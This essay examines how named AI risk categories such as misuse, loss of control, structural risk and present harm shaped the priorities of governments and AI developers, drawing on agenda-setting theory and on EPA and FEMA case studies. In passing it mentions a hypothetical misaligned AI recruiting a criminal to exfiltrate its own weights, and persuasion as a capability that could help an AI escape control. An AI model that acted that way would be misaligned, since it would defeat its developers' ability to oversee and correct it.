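# How AI risk categories shaped the priorities of governments and AI developers

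## What a risk category is, and who uses them

AI risk categories are the named classes into which governments and AI companies sort the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and discrimination. Most lists of these dangers change nothing. A heading on a list becomes a risk category when an organisation attaches something to it, such as a test that a model must pass before release, a legal rule, a team or a budget. Since 2023, governments have written laws and founded institutes around these categories, and the largest AI developers have built much of their safety work on them.

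### A danger and its heading

The dangers of AI and the categories used to describe them can change independently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Neither depends on its category, which people choose, and the review's own categories have changed. Its first edition, of January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves out all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, without suggesting that biased systems had become less common. Its stated reasons are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United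 Nations scientific panel, consider the broader concerns.

Different groups can also use the same term for different risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for those that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as job losses. In the European Union's AI Act, the term means a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. The risk that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore be systemic under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

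Some lists group AI risks by field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and others by how the harm comes about. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a developer needs different defences against a hostile user than against a hostile system. Their four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and they warn that real cases will mix them. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A list organised by field would probably put this case under cybersecurity.

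### The categories that recur

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The examples that come up most often are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Policy documents often group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN, which comes from defence planning.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. They objected that this directs attention to the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, which would make better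 engineering the remedy. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would not have removed that pressure.

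Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed a third, structural perspective. A structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, where no single person or fault is to blame. Suppose AI let one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines well enough to destroy them. The second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

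The choice between "accident" and "structural" also implies a view about blame. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that people cannot readily stop or correct. The second condition separates it from an ordinary accident. Bengio and colleagues count only scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and experts disagree sharply about how likely those are. Their review covers a slower, "passive" version, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control, mainly in other sections,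 and it discusses similar scenarios under human autonomy.

Present harm means damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, privacy loss or wrongful decisions. The name is a little misleading, because some harm that already happens, such as fraudsters using cloned voices to talk executives into transferring millions, is usually classed as misuse. Present harm is customarily associated with the AI ethics research community and contrasted with catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large harm such as mass deaths, which is the concern of the AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how the two communities diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective in the system, while ethics researchers look at the institutions around it and the old inequalities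 it reproduces on a larger scale.

Some ethics researchers reject the contrast. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that a definition of safety built around CBRN, hacking and loss of control settles "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Even readers who doubt the paper's explanation of why the line between the two falls where it does can accept that the line has effects, because an organisation that tests only for catastrophes will not find discrimination.

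Many of the tests and rules apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The group changes with every generation, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, even though it can still do everything it could do in 2023.

### Frames, agendas and mandates

A frame is a way of describing a situation that selects what is wrong, who caused it and what should be done. The standard account, *Framing* by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. American news coverage during the Cold War did all four at once. It presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be godless aggressors, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

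Framing can change people's choices without anyone saying anything false. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then accurately described the same two programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent now chose the certain option.

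It is less clear how far this applies to governments. The subjects had two options and a few lines of text, while a ministry has staff, months to decide and people lobbying it from several sides. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody. Readers with firm views may resist the frame.

An agenda is the short list of problems that an organisation is working on at a given time. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* uses the political scientist John Kingdon's definition, under which a problem is on the agenda if officials are paying it serious attention. The list has to be short because there are far more problems than attention and resources to address them, as *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) notes. A government can therefore sincerely acknowledge a danger in a speech without ever putting it on its agenda.

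An institution's mandate is the set of problems that its founders authorise and expect it to deal with. A mandate does not always come with money, staff or legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, assesses the risks of advanced AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no law allows the institute to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

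### One model, four offices

Suppose a company releases a model that can write to millions of people at once and tailor each message to its reader's worries, habits and turns of phrase. Many readers do what the messages suggest. Officials could describe this in at least four ways.

| Label | What is wrong | Who caused it | Which office acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | People lose money | The swindlers who send the messages | Police or a consumer-protection agency | Prosecution, refunds, checks on payments |
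| Election interference | Voters decide under hidden influence | A campaign or a foreign government | An electoral commission | Disclosure rules, removal of covert accounts |
| Dangerous capability | The model persuades on a scale that no person could | The developer | A government institute that tests AI | Tests before release, limits on access |
| Free speech | The state may silence lawful speakers | Officials who restrict the messages | The courts | Striking down the restrictions |

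The facts about the model are the same in every row, and none of the descriptions is false. Under the free-speech label, though, the problem is whoever tries to stop the messages, rather than the messages themselves. Some people are not covered by any row. For example, a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot and slowly gives up their own judgement to it has lost no money and may never vote. The testing institute might have noticed the capability, but it cannot help the user.

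The offices would also collect different evidence, and could reach different views of how large the danger is. Research on AI persuasion, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, illustrates this. A testing institute would look to controlled experiments, such as one with 76,977 participants in which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss policy issues with people. The models shifted agreement with a statement by about 12 percentage points. An electoral commission would care more about what circulates, and only around 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. The police would start from reported losses, which are bound to be too low because embarrassed victims often don't come forward. Based on this evidence alone, the institute could reasonably call the danger considerable, the commission could call it minor, and the police could call it unknown.

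Persuasion doesn't fit into a single risk category. Bengio and colleagues discuss it in connection with crime, political influence and human autonomy, and list it among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape control. Britain's AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, so at least one government office studies persuasion as a model capability.

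The facts still rule out some labels, though often more than one fits. If nearly every message asked for bank details, "fraud" would be the right word, and officials would be wrong to treat the matter as election interference.

### Who does the sorting

A handful of public bodies do much of this sorting for AI.

- The UK's AI Security Institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government that studies and tests advanced models.
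- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US Commerce Department set up in place of an earlier AI Safety Institute, evaluates models for the federal government.
- The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and companies that signed the accompanying code of practice have promised to report serious incidents to it.
- US states, California and New York among them, pass AI laws of their own.

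Three companies matter as much as any of these. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Each publishes a framework listing the dangers it tests new models for, so each has its own set of risk categories.

The priorities of these organisations have shifted several times since 2023. AI systems became far more capable over the same years, so growing danger alone may explain some of the shifts. But the organisations were also adding, renaming and dropping categories, and when an office changes its categories, it changes what it looks for and therefore what it is likely to find. Did priorities shift because the danger changed, or because people categorised it differently?

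## How public policy research explains which problems get attention

Decades before AI became a policy issue, political scientists and sociologists studied why problems such as drunk driving, nuclear power and crime get attention. They noticed that governments often neglect a serious problem for years and then act on it within months, although the problem has barely changed. They attribute much of this pattern to problem definition, the process by which people come to see a condition as a public problem of a particular kind.

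### From condition to problem

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon distinguished conditions from problems. People live with many bad conditions, such as harsh winters or incurable diseases, without expecting the government to do anything. A condition becomes a problem once people believe that somebody should act on it. A worsening statistic or a dramatic event can persuade them. Scientists' claims about global warming, for example, got little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of summer 1988.

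Public worry alone may not be enough to draw political attention to a problem. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism, yet as of March 2026 AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Many of these people may have seen the effects of AI as something policy could not control.

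Kingdon also noticed that the category a problem is put in can change what governments are expected to do about it, even when the facts are the same. American officials disagreed about whether disabled people's difficulty in using public transport was a transport problem or a civil rights problem. Subsidised taxis would be enough if it was a transport problem, but if it was a civil rights problem, disabled people were entitled to use the same trains as everyone else, and cities would have to put lifts into old subway stations at great expense.

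A problem also needs a solution that somebody has already worked out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that Kingdon described three separate "streams": problems, policies (the proposals that specialists develop) and politics (elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups). A major change becomes likely when all three streams meet in a "window of opportunity". Kingdon rejected the idea that a policymaker identifies a problem, the bureaucracy produces options and the policymaker then picks the best. Attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so specialists may have to prepare theirs before policymakers take an interest. People who miss the window have to wait for another, according to a passage from Kingdon in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

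Dangers that resemble old ones get attention more easily because governments can adapt existing policies to them. A government that already restricts exports of dangerous equipment can propose within weeks to restrict exports of dangerous software. It has no comparable proposal ready for the problem of people gradually letting machines make judgements for them.

### Who or what caused it

Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a condition becomes a problem when people stop blaming fate for it and start blaming human action. She sorted causal stories into four types by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended its consequences. The table shows the four types and where five AI dangers most obviously fit.

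| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: a machine or an obedient person carries out somebody else's will. AI: none of the five without dispute | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok. AI: accidents, loss of control |
| Guided action | Intentional cause: oppression, conspiracies, policies that harm people by design. AI: misuse | Inadvertent cause: carelessness, neglect, unforeseen side effects. AI: discrimination, structural risk |

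Political opponents fight over these categories because each implies a different culprit and remedy. Stone thought that accident and intent were the strongest positions to hold. The accused try to present the harm as an accident, which leaves nobody to punish, while their accusers try to show that somebody meant it. If the accusers cannot prove intent, they can argue instead that the culprit was careless, or foresaw the harm and took a calculated risk.

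Misuse is the easiest of the five to classify, since a person who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers acts on purpose and wants the result. But the hospital's lawyers might emphasize that the developer released the model without safeguards, which would shift part of the blame to carelessness. Blame for accidents shifts in the same way. In the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed, the explanation began with faulty vision software and ended with engineers who had switched off the emergency brake.

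Loss of control is much harder to classify. Stone lists runaway machines among her examples of accidental causes. But *Developing Causal Stories*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes her description of mechanical causes as things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans". An AI system that pursues exactly what its developers mistakenly rewarded would partly fit that description, except that the developers did not want the outcome. Someone who thinks that companies know the danger and build the systems anyway would call loss of control a calculated risk. If a future system had aims of its own, the intention would be the system's, and Stone's table covers only human intentions.

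Evidence might settle part of the dispute over where loss of control belongs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed on the state of the technology, but differed over how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. New evidence can bear on both points. Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, so more data may not help much with that dispute. The podcast favours scientific and technological arguments, however, which could make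 the dispute over existential risk look more factual than it is elsewhere.

Discrimination can fit at least three categories. Suppose a company trains a hiring system on its past decisions and the system rejects qualified women. The company would probably call this an unforeseen side effect. A critic could reply that the system reproduces the preferences of the managers who made those decisions. If the company saw the pattern in its test results and kept using the system, the critic could reasonably argue that the discrimination was intentional.

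Structural risk is placed under inadvertent causes mostly because no other category fits better. Each company in a race acts deliberately, but none intends the overall result. Stone discussed such complex causes separately from her table and thought them of little use in politics, because there is nobody to hold responsible and no obvious point at which to intervene. A structural explanation may still be correct even if it is of little political use.

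### Who owns it

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield used "ownership" to mean a group's power to shape how the public defines a problem. Americans largely blamed road deaths on drunk drivers, though the same deaths could have drawn attention to cars that protected their occupants badly, or to bars that customers could reach only by car. He also distinguished the person who causes a problem from the office with the duty to solve it, and pointed out that some groups work hard to avoid owning a problem. A car maker, for example, has little to gain from becoming the recognised authority on road deaths.

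Nobody clearly owned AI as a public issue when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined who was trying to define it in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally led public opinion. The study collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI from 2000 to 2023. People from universities and research institutes wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The preliminary findings were that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate, and that it had shifted towards short-term risks from 2022 onwards. The shift is a little surprising because much of the international coverage after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development concerned human extinction. Writing opinion pieces is only a weak form of ownership, however, because it lets academics influence how readers think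 about AI but gives them no power to inspect a model or fine a company.

### Competition for room

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource that groups compete for, each trying to establish its own problem. Every arena in which people debate problems has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. A few problems become widely known, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most get very little.

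This account departed from "natural history" models. In those models, according to *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991), a problem passes fairly quickly through a series of stages towards resolution or demise. In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, a problem can lose its place to a more dramatic one while it is still getting worse. Advocates of the displaced problem then look for a new way to define it. Activity in one arena can also prompt activity in another. For example, a newspaper investigation can lead to a hearing, which gives newspapers more to report.

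A hearing on extinction would have to displace one on discrimination only if the total attention governments give to AI were fixed. Governments have created new AI institutes and held new summits since 2023, so attention to one AI danger may instead have displaced attention to a problem unrelated to AI.

### Long stability and sudden change

Once one definition of a problem prevails, it can last for decades. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) began *The Politics of Disequilibrium* with nuclear power. Americans believed in 1955 that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

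Baumgartner and Jones's explanation, punctuated equilibrium theory, starts from the fact that Congress and the president can consider only a few issues at a time. Groups of specialists handle the rest out of public view. If a single interest dominates such a group, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. An institution is responsible for the issue, and a simple, widely accepted image justifies the arrangement. For civilian nuclear power, the image was economic progress and technical expertise. As long as people accept the image, outsiders stay away, and the specialists can counteract pressure for change and keep policy stable.

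The monopoly weakens when opponents change the image of the issue, as they did by linking it to danger and environmental damage. People who previously had no reason to get involved then feel entitled to intervene. Opponents can also choose their venue, the institution that will decide the issue. A campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in a state legislature or a court. Each success attracts more participants, and a small change in circumstances can then produce a very large change in policy. The institutions that reformers set up during such a change usually outlast public interest, so an agency can keep the definition of a problem that was current when it was founded.

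American crime policy shows how hard it is to find the cause of a sudden policy change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe how Congress passed a major crime law in 1968 and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising, and riots broke out in many cities. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose at the same time. They concluded that nobody could say which of these three measures of attention was the primary cause.

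### What to expect for AI

Taken together, these theories lead to fairly definite expectations.

- Dangers with a human culprit should reach the agenda sooner than dangers with diffuse causes, since blame is easier to assign. Misuse should come before structural risk.
- Dangers that fall within an existing agency's mandate should also move faster, because the agency has staff, a budget and remedies to offer. This favours weapons and hacking, which defence and security agencies already handle.
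- Discrimination should do well where a strong equality or data-protection agency exists and poorly elsewhere, since its culprit is so often in dispute.
- A settled definition should persist until a shock, such as a disaster, a change of government or a technical breakthrough, lets new participants in.

Loss of control got attention much sooner than this research would predict. Newspapers around the world were covering it within months of ChatGPT's release, even though people don't agree on who is to blame for it and no agency was dedicated to it before 2023.

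Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* applies Kingdon's ideas to the US AI policy agenda. Ethics came up strikingly often in policy documents, but in general terms. The events and statistics given as reasons to act were mostly economic or geopolitical, and broad ethical statements often did not become specific policies. Schiff suggests that the available solutions may have been technically impractical or politically unacceptable, and that agencies in some sectors had limited room to act. In Kingdon's terms, ethics had entered the problem stream, but the policy stream held too few usable proposals.

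Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why early AI laws in US states often won support from both parties. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four episodes of lawmaking in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI did not yet belong to any established policy area, so campaigners could choose whether to present an algorithm as a matter of insurance, policing or employment, and could pick the area where the parties disagreed least. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", as distinct from venue shopping, in which a campaigner chooses between institutions such as a court and a legislature. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, and as lobbying became better organised.

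This is some of the most direct evidence that the heading under which lawmakers consider AI affects the politics that follow. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, although the sample resembled the full population fairly well. A more serious limitation is that all four case studies concern laws that passed, so they cannot rule out that promoters of failed bills chose a favourable policy area just as skilfully.

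The public's causal stories about AI may also be becoming more fixed. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. If so, politicians would already have audiences for competing accounts of who is to blame.

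### Can these theories be wrong?

A sceptic could say that such theories can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If misuse rises up the agenda, researchers can point to its human culprit. If loss of control rises without one, they can point to the preference for drama that Hilgartner and Bosk describe. If structural risk stays at the bottom, they can say its policy window has not opened, and if it suddenly reaches the top, they can say the window has opened. Researchers usually identify a window by the policy that came through it, so the explanation is close to circular.

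The objection is often fair when people use these ideas loosely, but some of the predictions can be proved wrong. If governments adjusted smoothly to changing conditions, yearly changes in their spending should roughly form a bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts far more tiny and huge changes than that, and fewer moderate ones. Baumgartner and colleagues report this pattern in records of US federal spending since the Second World War. However, the test requires many budget lines, and it can't predict which line will jump or when.

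For AI, the prediction about culprits and agencies is the most useful, because it would clearly be wrong if a structural danger got a law, a budget and an office before a misuse danger of similar size. The prediction about shocks is much weaker, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that researchers can find a breakthrough shortly before almost any change of policy.

If misuse did get attention first, as predicted, the reason could be that it has a culprit or that it was the most pressing danger. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which only the label or only the danger changed.

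## How to tell the effect of framing from the effect of danger

The claim that risk categories changed what governments and companies did about AI combines three claims, and a critic can attack each one separately.

1. People could reasonably have drawn the categories differently.
2. Money, staff, laws and research went where the categories pointed.
3. If the dangers had been the same and the categories different, those resources would have gone elsewhere.

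The last claim is the hardest to establish, and it doesn't follow from the other two. For example, a city could have numbered its bus routes differently, and passengers use the numbers to choose a bus, but most of them would travel to the same places if the numbers changed.

### Objections to the three premises

The categories may simply follow real differences between dangers. Checking whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen takes biologists, and checking whether it can break into a network takes security engineers, so almost anyone would list these separately. Drawing up a whole list leaves more room for choice. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that grouping hazards requires value choices, which can affect how the risks rank. *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky, 2001) reviewed more than forty projects in which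 American officials ranked environmental risks, and no two used the same list. Vermont treated outdoor air pollution as one problem, while the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had treated it as three. Most of the lists still resembled the EPA's, perhaps because the subject has natural divisions, or perhaps only because officials copied the agency, since many of them started from a guidebook it published in 1993.

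Even where funding matches a risk category, the funding may have come first. An office that has worked on hacking for years may add "AI-enabled cyberattacks" to its list of risks to describe what its staff already do. An organization may also relabel existing funding, for example by giving a team a new title while its work stays the same. Good evidence that a category attracted resources therefore has to include some change in the work, such as a test that nobody ran before.

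Nobody can rerun history with different risk categories, but psychologists have run small experiments that vary the categories people are given. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people at an American university, mostly students, to divide a financial aid budget of $42.6 million among six income brackets. About half of them saw five brackets for families earning up to $75,000 a year and one for everybody above. The others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The poorer families received 94.7 percent of the money when they were split into five brackets and 49.4 percent when they were grouped into one. Participants in both groups favoured the poor, but they also tended to spread money across whatever brackets they were shown. The effect remained clear in a second experiment, in which people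 saw both sets of brackets and knew that their student number determined which set they would use.

An official whose form lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on four lines and "societal harms" on one might do the same. But the money in the aid experiment was imaginary, and other researchers repeated a related experiment three times without finding its effect, in which the arrangement of sweets in bowls seemed to change which ones people took. The aid experiment makes it plausible that different categories would have moved resources, but, like Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, it can't show that a ministry would be as easily influenced.

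### Four rival explanations

The simplest alternative to framing as an explanation is that officials and companies worked on the worst dangers for which they had good evidence. A sensible defender of this view would multiply the size of each harm by its probability, give extra weight to irreversible harms, and ask how much good additional effort would do. A danger that has never killed anyone could then rightly come first, and a widespread one could come last because other bodies already deal with it. But a defender can adjust the severity estimates to fit any budget, so a fair test needs estimates from people who did not have to justify the budget.

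Governments don't always respond to dangers in such a measured way. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, compared nine British systems for regulating risks, from dangerous dogs to pesticides in drinking water. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), the book considered the type of risk, public attitudes and organised interests as influences, and found no uniform approach even within one country. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* tests the idea that the state does only the minimum needed to correct failures of markets and the courts. Of four cases, only the regulation of dangerous dogs fitted this idea, and not completely. In the other cases, regulation was sometimes heavier than expected and sometimes lighter, so public opinion and well-organised interest groups may also have shaped it.

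The next rival explanation is the interests of companies and donors. An AI company might prefer to focus on dangers that it can test for in its own laboratory and reduce with a filter, rather than on dangers that would require it to sell to fewer customers. A donor who pays for research on one danger also creates experts on it, and governments later ask those experts for advice. The company and the donor may sincerely believe that they have picked the most important danger, and they may be right.

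Party politics could produce strong but misleading evidence that a label affected funding. A new minister who dislikes a predecessor's programme might rename it and halve its budget. Someone who looked only at the programme would see the label change and the money fall soon afterwards, and might conclude that the new label caused the cut, when the election led to both.

The remaining explanation is that effort went to whichever dangers existing agencies already handled. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987), written by the director of the EPA's policy analysis office, described how this happens. Long-established programmes acquire employees and outside supporters who defend them. They also accumulate measurements and engineering data that justify spending more on them, while poor data make it hard to justify spending on a new problem. The evidence then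 favours dangers that have already received research funding.

These rival explanations can be true even if framing also had an effect. If donors chose a category and the category then attracted public money, the donors and the category both made a difference. Framing had no effect only if the money would have gone to the same place without the category.

### Four tests

Researchers can compare when a risk label appeared, when evidence of the danger emerged and when spending changed. If spending shifted after the label appeared, but evidence that the danger had grown came much later or never, framing becomes a more likely explanation. If the evidence came first, danger is the simpler explanation. But spending before the evidence arrives may still be sensible preparation, like building a flood wall during a dry decade. The dates can also be misleading, because officials may hold secret evidence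 and because budgets take so long that money arriving after a label may have been agreed before it.

The most direct test is to change a label while the danger stays the same, and the financial aid experiment is a clean version of it. The equivalent in government would be to rename an institute, or move a danger to another heading, and see whether the staff do different work. Other things usually change along with a label, so a change made while the same party and minister stay in office is better evidence than one that follows an election. It is also hard to be sure that an AI danger has stayed the same, because developers release more capable models every few months.

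Another way to separate the two effects is to look at cases where a danger changed but its label didn't. If a danger shrinks and its budget doesn't, or a danger grows and nobody starts working on it, the old categories may be keeping effort where it was. If effort shifts soon after the danger changes, the categories probably matter little. But agencies that protect their budgets would cause the same delay under any categories. A danger may also have shrunk because of the money spent on it, in which case cutting the budget would bring it back.

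One way to separate the two effects is to compare places that categorize the same danger differently. Britain regulated radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, under one system in homes and another in workplaces. The gas and the disease are the same, so a difference in strictness might come from the category. But it might also arise because a workplace has an employer whom the state can hold responsible, while a home may have only the person who lives there. Comparing countries is also difficult, because those that label an AI danger differently also differ in their laws, parties and industries. Countries also copy one another, so two governments with the same policy may not be two independent pieces of evidence.

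### What the EPA's staff found in 1987

Two American cases from outside AI show how much the tests can settle. In 1986 the head of the EPA asked some 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare the problems it might tackle. They ranked 31 problems and published the result in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. According to Morgenstern, they ranked each problem separately for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility, and often relied on their own judgement because data were lacking. The table compares some of their rankings with the agency's effort and with opinion polls.

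| Problem | Remaining risk, as staff judged it | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium |
| Accidental chemical releases | High | Low | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. Chemical accidents were an exception, since the agency did little about them even though its staff and the public both took them seriously.

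This is good evidence that the EPA was not simply working on the worst dangers, though there were some legitimate reasons for the mismatch. The staff estimated the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem such as industrial water pollution could rank low because the agency had already spent heavily on it. Morgenstern did not think this explained hazardous waste, where risks looked low even without a long history of effort. The staff also did not consider how easy each risk was to reduce. Some of the neglected problems were mainly another agency's job, and the EPA had no clear legal authority over others, such as indoor air pollution.

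It is much less certain that the categories caused the mismatch. GAO, the congressional audit office now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the EPA's priorities in *Environmental Protection* (1991) and blamed public perceptions of risk and the dozen or so laws that the agency administered. These laws tended to cover one medium, such as air or water, or one type of pollutant, and had led to separate offices, each concentrating on its own area. Because the categories and the offices both came from the laws, any effect of the categories is almost impossible to separate from an effect of the offices. Public opinion may also have depended on whether anyone could be blamed, since a leaking waste dump has an owner, while radon seeping out of the ground has, in Stone's terms, no culprit.

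The headings may even have affected the estimates of danger. The staff drew their 31 problems roughly along the lines of existing programmes, so some overlapped. A waste site that leaks into drinking water, for example, could be a waste problem or a water problem. The staff spread threats to groundwater over at least five headings, including active waste sites, abandoned waste sites and storage tanks, and all of these ranked medium or low. A single heading for groundwater might have ranked higher. The agency's outside scientific advisers reviewed the ranking in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), using a different approach and declining to rank health risks at all. It is somewhat reassuring that they still found that federal laws and EPA resources followed public perceptions more than science.

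The aftermath was a small test of what happens when the evidence changes but the categories don't. Konisky writes that the study did not immediately lead the EPA to reallocate resources. The agency did start to weigh budget changes by how much they would reduce risk, and GAO recorded that the EPA's guidance for the 1994 budget told regional offices to request money for high-risk areas. Better information about danger therefore changed the agency's requests over several years, though its laws and offices slowed the change. People with other aims also found the ranking useful, and LSU Law writes that it later became a "cudgel" in the campaign to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

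### Terrorism and hurricanes after 2001

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had long prepared for "all hazards", with terrorism as one danger alongside floods, fires and earthquakes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed FEMA in 2003. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) examined the department's grants for first responders, meaning local police, fire and medical crews.

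For the 2005 fiscal year, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three programmes explicitly for terrorism and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards, so terrorism received about 71 percent of the total. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion. Funding for all hazards had also grown, but more slowly, so the new priority did not at first take money from preparing for floods and fires. The proposal for 2006, however, would have raised terrorism grants to about $2.6 billion and cut all-hazards programmes to about $720 million. Florida's 2004 hurricanes did not reverse the trend, although one bad season is a reminder of a danger, not proof that it has grown.

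Responders' needs for terrorism and other disasters differed much less than the funding did. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department said responders should have applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, which requires intelligence work that isn't needed for hurricanes. The last, protecting critical infrastructure, was clearly classified too narrowly. The department linked it only to terrorism, but GAO pointed out that many of the tasks involved would help in any disaster. Shatterproof glass, for example, protects people from storms as well as bombs.

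It is harder to say that the heading changed spending, because the attacks gave officials both a new label and strong evidence of a danger they had underestimated. Congress and the president then ordered a special emphasis on terrorism. Some of the spending also came before the reorganisation that might have explained it. GAO testified in April 2005 that the office in charge of the main grants had managed about $10.5 billion since fiscal 2002, a year that began before the department existed.

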